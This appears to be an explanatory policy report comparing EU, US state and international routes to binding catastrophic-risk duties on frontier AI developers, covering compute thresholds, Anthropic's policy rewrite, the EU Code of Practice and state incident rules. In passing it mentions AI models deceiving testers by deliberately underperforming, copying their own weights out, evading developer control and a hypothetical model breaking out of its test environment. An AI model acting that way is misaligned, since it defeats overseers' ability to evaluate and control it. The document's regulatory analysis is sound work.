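# EU, US and international routes to binding duties on frontier AI developers

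## What a binding duty is and how the routes can be compared

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies train them, and legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules that make those companies manage catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of California's statute in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control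 of its developer or user.

Five kinds of law could impose such duties. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is in force and has applied to makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Among the US states, California has applied SB 53 since 1 January 2026, and similar laws enacted in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. The US Congress has enacted nothing comparable, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives as background to the states' activity. Federal duties existed only in bills as of early October 2026. Britain has no statute aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models, and its government had introduced no bill for one by the same date. International agreements on AI have so far addressed governments, and none in force puts a duty directly on a developer.

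### Whom the laws cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains an AI model above a computing threshold set by law. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the individual calculations used to fit a model to its training data. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach it. The count includes both the first training run and any further training by the developer, so a company that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by reward) exceeds the threshold. A company that has started a run and intends to use that much computing power is already a frontier developer. Computing power that the finished model uses to answer questions does not count. The AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

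Computing power is an attractive measure because a developer knows the figure in advance. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the thresholds every year, and to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can check. A test of what the model can do would measure the risk more directly. But Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has built its own safety policy around capability thresholds, and Anthropic (2026) reports that they proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. A statute that depended on such a test would probably lead to a dispute over every new model.

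Computing power is still only a proxy. The threshold is fixed, and many more models are expected to exceed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 operations in 2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections hold, a law written for a few companies at the frontier will cover many that are well behind it. The threshold can also miss dangerous models. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation. The Department of Technology can only recommend a new figure, so changing the threshold requires another act of the legislature.

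Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Committee staff of the California State Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" for developers of the most powerful and expensive models. New York first defined large developers by computing power, then switched to California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a laboratory inside a large corporation cannot avoid the heavier duties just because its own sales are small. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised several billion dollars and sells almost nothing could train a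 frontier model and remain outside the heavier tier until the year after its sales pass $500 million.

### Promises and duties

A binding duty is an obligation whose breach has a legal consequence. A voluntary commitment may be just as detailed, and a company may keep it for years, but the company can withdraw it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* illustrates this.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.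 On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a complete rewrite that dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the company's narrower promise to pause as a response to a collective action problem, in which a developer that pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and loses its own ability to do safety research. The announcement added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic had foreseen for later models. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it alone has, or is about to have, a model able to automate much of the work of top research teams. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong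 case that catastrophic risk is contained. After readers complained that this left the company's freedom to pause unclear, Anthropic (2026) revised the wording in April. In the version of 8 July 2026, it also undertakes to "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances.

Williams and Freund think the rewrite took away less than the headlines suggested, because the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund also point out that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and they prefer an honest policy to a pledge that nobody would keep. They were still concerned about the loss of the pledge, since breaking it would have brought public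 scrutiny and perhaps regulators. That seems right, and it suggests that the force of a voluntary commitment lies in the embarrassment of breaking it, which weakens once the company has explained itself in advance. Anthropic could change the policy without the agreement of anyone outside the company. The change needed a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, and approval by the board after it consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees within Anthropic's own governance.

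Voluntary commitments still have some value. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. That is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist and cost money to run.

SB 53 had been in effect for just under eight weeks when the rewrite came, counting from the date in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and to comply with that framework. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California has thus turned a promise into a duty, but an unusual one, because the company still writes the text. The company may also amend the framework if it publishes any material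 change with a justification within 30 days, and no clause forbids a change that weakens it. Anthropic keeps its statutory commitments in a document separate from its policy, and states that the policy does not use the legal definition of catastrophic risk.

The statute binds smaller frontier developers less strongly. They must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that ignores these duties therefore faces no fine under the chapter itself, though some other remedy in Californian law may apply.

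Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is also an argument for law, since a duty that applies to every competitor removes the disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic accepts this, and in its policy describes third-party governance of all relevant developers as the likely best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund reply that, by this logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation than it does.

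### How each instrument comes to bind a company

An EU regulation is directly applicable in every member state under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, whereas a directive sets a goal and leaves each member state to pass its own law. The AI Act is a regulation, so a company in San Francisco that offers a model on the European market has duties under the Act itself, with no need for a French or Irish statute.

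A state statute applies within the state's jurisdiction, which is broad for software. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert. Crowell & Moring conclude that the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which includes effectively every major frontier developer in the world. This is a reading of the statutory text, and a court might allow states less reach. A federal statute applies throughout the United States and, under the Constitution, prevails over conflicting state law. An Act of Parliament has the same effect in Britain.

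Treaties are slower. A treaty binds the states that join it, and a government that signs one normally still has to ratify it, which in the United States takes the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A national law then usually has to impose the obligation on companies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing statute for American companies in October 1998. A treaty on frontier AI would probably need the same steps in each country that has a leading laboratory, and laboratories in a country that stayed out would have no duties under it.

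### Federal floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and its effect depends on which kind Congress chooses. In an invented example, a state requires developers to report a serious incident within three days, and Congress then passes a law with a ten-day limit. Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum, so the state keeps its stricter limit, and a developer satisfies both laws by reporting within three days. If the state had allowed 30 days, the federal ten-day limit would have replaced its rule. Under ceiling preemption, no state may ask for more than the federal standard, so the three-day limit no longer applies and every developer in the country has ten days.

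The value of a ceiling therefore depends on the federal duty that comes with it and on how the ceiling is worded. If Congress barred the states from regulating frontier developers and required little itself, developers would have fewer duties than before. A clause that displaces state rules on incident reports leaves audit rules in place, while one that displaces every state law "related to" AI might leave no state rules. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also overrides any rule on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

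### The Brussels effect

Rules can also spread to other jurisdictions without any formal power to impose them there. *The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, names five conditions under which EU rules come to govern conduct elsewhere. The EU needs a market so large that companies will not give it up, and it needs regulatory capacity (the expertise and sanctions to enforce its rules). It must also choose stringent standards. The rules must fall on inelastic targets, chiefly consumers, who stay where they are when regulation tightens, whereas capital can leave. Finally, the company's conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that for legal, technical or economic reasons it costs less to follow one standard everywhere than to run a separate version for Europe.

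The last condition is the interesting one for AI because a company trains a model once for the whole world. A duty that alters training is therefore hard to confine to Europe, unlike a duty to file a document with an office in Brussels. A company can also release a model late in Europe, or not at all.

Bradford distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto effect, companies voluntarily apply the European rule to their worldwide business, and no other country changes its law. In the de jure effect, other legislatures copy the rule, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs. Whether the AI Act has had either effect is an empirical question.

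Both mechanisms can operate inside one country. Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the Illinois legislature copied substantially from the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard because developers will operate in those states and nationwide. Only California's law was in effect when the firm wrote this, so the claim is better read as a forecast about company practice.

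### Four tests

A single score cannot summarize how the five routes differ, and a law can do well on one test and badly on another.

A law's reach is the range of leading laboratories, models and stages of development it covers. It can be judged mostly by comparing the legal text with the facts about which companies train which models. The stage of development is easy to overlook, but a duty that begins at release does not cover a model that a company uses internally for months beforehand. SB 53 therefore separately requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

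A law's text is a poorer guide to its durability, meaning how likely it is to keep its force against repeal, delay, preemption, court challenge or withdrawal. The main evidence is the record of past attempts to undo or weaken such laws and how each ended. That record is short for frontier AI, since California's law has been in effect for only nine months, so some of the evidence has to come from older regulation in other industries. A law can also lose scope while staying in place, as when New York narrowed its definition of a large developer nine months before its law was due to take effect.

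Enforcement strength covers a regulator's powers, penalties and staff, and its willingness to use them. The maximum fine is the easiest of these to look up and perhaps the least informative. California's cap of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and much less for the leading laboratories. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. A regulator's conduct is better evidence, including how many people it has hired, what information it has demanded and whether it has ever penalised anyone.

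Marginal tractability is how much additional effort by advocates is likely to change an outcome, given the effort already made. A law that will pass anyway scores low, however valuable it is, and so does one that cannot pass. This is the hardest of the four to judge because the evidence comes from past campaigns, and it is unclear what would have happened without them. A campaign's apparent failure can also be misleading. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much broader Californian bill on frontier models, which looked at the time like a complete loss for the campaign. He then convened a working group, and the legislature wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

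## What EU law requires of frontier developers

The EU's duties on frontier developers are in Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The duties fall on a model's "provider", which the Act defines as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it on the EU market under their own name.

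### Which models carry the heaviest duties

Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of that article of the AI Act as amended to 27 July 2026, places a much smaller group of these models in the systemic-risk category because they have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which a cluster of 100,000 chips would perform in about three days.

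The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria in *Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, begin with the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the data and the computing power. The European Commission also mentions the number of users and access to tools. The Commission could therefore apply the EU's duties to a model that reached the frontier with little computing power, while California would need a new statute to cover it.

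Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary, explains that the argument must be based on what the model can do. The provider must substantiate the argument, and if the Commission finds that it has not, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

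### The duties themselves

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk. A company that gives away the weights (the trained parameters) of a frontier model therefore has the same duties as one that sells access to it.

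Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development as well as its sale and use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

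Article 55 sets out these duties in less than a page. It does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days a company has to report a cyberattack.

### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies most of the missing detail. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which was published on 10 July 2025 and contains ten commitments.

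A signatory first writes a safety framework describing when during development it will run quick evaluations, how much risk it will accept, and which safeguards each level of risk calls for. In the framework, the company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some advance notice. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. At least every 12 months after release, the company checks whether the framework is still adequate and records any departures from it. Updates must keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art", so a signatory has less room than a Californian developer to weaken its own text.

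For each model, the company then examines four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

The evaluation rules are meant to keep a company from underestimating its own model. Testers must work at least as skilfully as the attackers in the risk scenario, and their methods must reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming on a test. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations.

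Outside evaluators must test the model too. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company and have expertise in the risk concerned. A company may proceed without them if it searched early, found nobody qualified, and counts their absence as extra uncertainty. It may also skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This second exception matters little for a company's most capable new model, because the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.

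The company judges whether a risk is acceptable using risk tiers, which resemble the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. For cyberattacks, a company might set one tier at finding known kinds of flaw in small programs, and the next at breaking into a defended corporate network unaided. A model that has reached only the lower tier needs that tier's safeguards, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something. Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it does not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Because the company sets the tiers itself, a lax one could set them too high, and the only check would be the AI Office's scrutiny of its justification.

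Signatories to the Code must protect their models at least against insiders and against outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum does not include state intelligence services, but a company must also protect against any other attacker it expects. The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider that might copy its own weights, so signatories must run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). They must also keep a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased model.

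All this evidence goes into a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the decision to proceed, name the conditions that would undermine it, and include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also covers how the company has used the model to build or oversee other models, and the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The company sends the report by the day of release, redacting only what national security law requires, but does not need the Office's approval to release the model. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days after release. The company normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

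The deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm, and run from the moment the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

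A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The public learns less, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

### What signing changes

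Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Article 53 gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company complies, only to companies that follow a harmonised standard. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signatories as enjoying the presumption. The Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The opinion is non-binding, and the Commission could still find that a signatory had breached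 Article 55.

A company that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same duties. Under *Article 55*, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not list which means are adequate. Since the Code is the only detailed benchmark the Commission has endorsed, a non-signatory will probably have to explain where its own methods differ and why they work as well.

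The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for breaking a commitment in the Code alone. Article 101 does require it to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The Code is voluntary, and a company that left it would still be bound by Article 55 but would lose a convenient way of showing compliance.

### Which developers and which stages the Act reaches

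The Act applies once a company places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Even a free service counts if the company supplies it commercially. A company that builds its model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in Europe has also placed the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Act therefore covers every leading American laboratory with European customers. Providers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

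The EU AI Act covers much less of what happens before a model's release than after it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it comes to market, and Article 3(63) excludes models in that phase from the definition of a general-purpose model. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

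The recitals, which explain the Act's articles, complicate this conclusion. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act*, 2024), a limit that does not appear in Article 3(63). Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the duties can apply to a model used internally if the process is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a company that relied on Article 2(8) would have a reasonable case.

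### A model used internally before release

In an invented example, a Californian laboratory decides on 1 December to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell it in Europe the following autumn. Training runs from January to the end of March. Staff use the model internally from April, American customers get it on 1 September, and European customers get it on 1 October.

The company must notify the European Commission by 15 December because it already knows that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The duty applies even before training begins, although the company might argue that a model still in development falls outside the definition. On that reading, the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would have little purpose. The Commission also states that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

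Article 2(8) probably suspends the duties in Article 55 during training and testing. A laboratory that has signed the Code has still promised to settle its framework by 12 January, run quick evaluations at the points the framework sets, secure the weights and stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. These promises cover the model's whole lifecycle, but the Commission would struggle to fine a laboratory for breaking them before release, because a fine requires a breach of the Act.

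The internal use from April to September is the hardest stage to classify. Experiments on the model are plainly research. If the model also maintains the software behind a chatbot that Europeans already use, the Commission's FAQ suggests that Article 55 applies, because the model now supports a service to third parties. A frontier laboratory would probably also use the model to write code and run experiments for its next one. The company could argue that the exclusion covers this use because it is research and development in the ordinary sense, but it may also be the riskiest use if the model is hard to control. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

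The American release changes little in Europe because the Act's definition of placing on the market covers only the EU market. Before the European release on 1 October, the laboratory must appoint its representative and prepare its documentation. If it is a signatory, it must also complete the full risk assessment and the outside evaluations before the release, and file its Model Report by that date unless the AI Office allows the short delay. The AI Office may therefore first see a detailed assessment of the model six months after employees began working with it.

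If the laboratory never offered the model in Europe, it would not have to file a report. It could use the large model to train a smaller one and sell only the smaller one. The smaller model could still count as general-purpose, since Technology's Legal Edge reports that efficient variants inherit this status from the larger model they are based on. The large model would remain outside the Act as long as the laboratory used it only for research.

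### The Commission's powers

Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a company deals with one regulator on its model instead of 27. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, restates this rule. The Commission's powers are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation a provider must keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, itself or through independent experts. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

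Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request mitigation only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a worrying Model Report alone is not enough. The provider may offer its own remedy during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make it binding. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall applies to models on the market, and no clause expressly allows the Commission to halt a training run.

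Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose them for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, for withholding information or access, and for ignoring a measure it has requested. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These articles set the limits of what the Commission may do to a provider, and each power is optional. Readers cannot tell from the text whether the AI Office has enough specialists to find the weaknesses in a Model Report, or whether companies file candid ones. The Act and the Code repeatedly use words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which will mean little until the Office applies them to a particular company. The Commission has indicated that it will start with technical dialogues with providers, its "first tool of choice", and can use its formal powers where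 dialogue is insufficient.

### Changing the rules without a new act

The Commission can change important parts of this regime without new legislation. The 2024 text of Article 56 lets it approve a code of practice by implementing act (a Commission measure that a committee of member states votes on) and so give the code "general validity" in the EU. The July 2026 amendments reworded that article, but the Commission describes the same procedure for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Approval would strengthen the Code's legal standing but probably not force companies to follow it, because Articles 53 and 55 would still let them comply by other means.

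Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the computing threshold when technological change makes this necessary. The Commission does so by delegated act, a measure with the force of law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can update the criteria for designating models in the same way.

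The Commission's power to change the compute threshold could help the Act keep up with the technology, but it could also narrow the law. Under pressure from industry, the Commission could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. Developers would then have no Article 55 duties for models between those figures, unless the Commission designated the models individually. Blocking the change would take a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

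## What California, New York and Illinois require

The American state laws cover training and internal use, two stages that the AI Act does not clearly cover, but they require much less of a company at each stage. Only California's SB 53 is in effect. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, start on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays two of its main duties until 2028. New York's law is easy to misread because it has two versions. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the original text before any of it took effect.

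### What the three laws share

New York and Illinois have adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for a large one. In all three states, the model must also be a foundation model, meaning one that is trained on broad data, has general output and can adapt to many tasks. A weather-forecasting model would fall outside the laws however much computing power its training used.

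New York and Illinois also use the definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), including its exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" outside AI models, from lawful federal activity, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not contribute materially. The exclusion for public information could matter for biological weapons, since a developer can argue that someone with enough patience would find the same steps in published papers. None of the statutes specifies how similar the form must be.

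A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, relevant standards, how the company updates the framework, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

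The company must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of release. A smaller frontier developer's report only needs to give contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The system cards that leading companies already publish with new models can serve as the report.

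Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones also may not make them about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

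### Duty by duty

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
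| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Registration | No | Yes, renewed every 2 years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
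| Who can sue for these fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Where the table gives no separate date, a duty starts when the state's law takes effect.

New York and Illinois follow California in fining only large frontier developers. The fines are much smaller than the EU's. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of $600 million under the AI Act's 3% rule and $3 million for a repeated violation in New York. But none of the three state laws defines a single violation, so an Attorney General might count each missing document or each model separately.

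Law firms differ on when the Illinois duties begin. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes two start dates, one for the framework and audit duties and one for the rest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, lists 2028 as the start date for transparency reports as well. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the framework and audit duties in 2028 but gives no separate date for transparency reports, so they fall under the general start date of 1 January 2027. In the first year, a large developer's report must therefore summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Companies that already have a framework for California can use it.

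The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million during 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would start on 1 April. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first reports until well after January 2028.

### What counts as an incident

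The three deadlines differ more than the table suggests, because they run from different moments. If a company's staff learn enough at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and confirm it a week later, Illinois requires a report by noon on 4 March. New York's 72 hours run from either reasonable belief or a determination that the incident occurred. The text does not specify which governs, so the company might claim to have until 11 March. California allows 15 days from discovery, so its deadline would be 16 or 23 March, depending on which day counts as the discovery.

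The definition of a critical safety incident probably matters more than these deadlines. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The theft of a frontier model that the thief has not yet used is therefore not reportable in any of the three states. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory would have five days to report the same theft.

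If a model breaks out of its test environment and does $10 million of damage to another company's servers, the incident may also go unreported. Nobody is hurt and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, so the duty to report would depend on whether the model had deceived its developer and how much that raised the risk. California encourages voluntary reports about models below the computing threshold, but has no similar clause for near misses involving frontier models.

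The public learns little from the reports companies file. All three states exempt these reports from freedom-of-information requests and publish only an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029.

### Internal use and the people who see it

State officials should learn about a model earlier than the EU's AI Office does. The Californian laboratory in the previous section's example starts training its model in January and uses it internally from April. If it is a large frontier developer, it must have a published framework before training begins. By about July, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. If these events take place in 2028, it must also send summaries to New York and Illinois.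 The AI Office may receive nothing detailed until 1 October.

A summary contains much less than the EU's Model Report, though, and the states do not require the underlying test results. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that has made no assessment during the quarter has nothing to send. It might be in breach of its own framework, which has to describe how the company assesses internal use, but only if the framework commits it to a timetable.

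Employees are the other source of information about internal use. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report and pass the reports to directors every quarter.

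The weakness in California's whistleblower protection is its definition of a covered employee, which includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something alarming has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois uses the same definition and a similar reporting channel, and leaves remedies to its general Whistleblower Act, which it amended for the purpose. New York dropped whistleblower protection from its final text, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes, so employees there depend on the state's ordinary labour law.

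### What the laws leave to the developer

The states set the topics that a safety framework must cover, and the company decides what to say about each. No statute sets an acceptable level of risk, names a test that a model must pass or specifies a safeguard. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the use of outside assessors, and a company could probably comply by explaining that it rarely uses them. New York's slightly stricter wording requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which gives the Attorney General a better argument against a vague framework.

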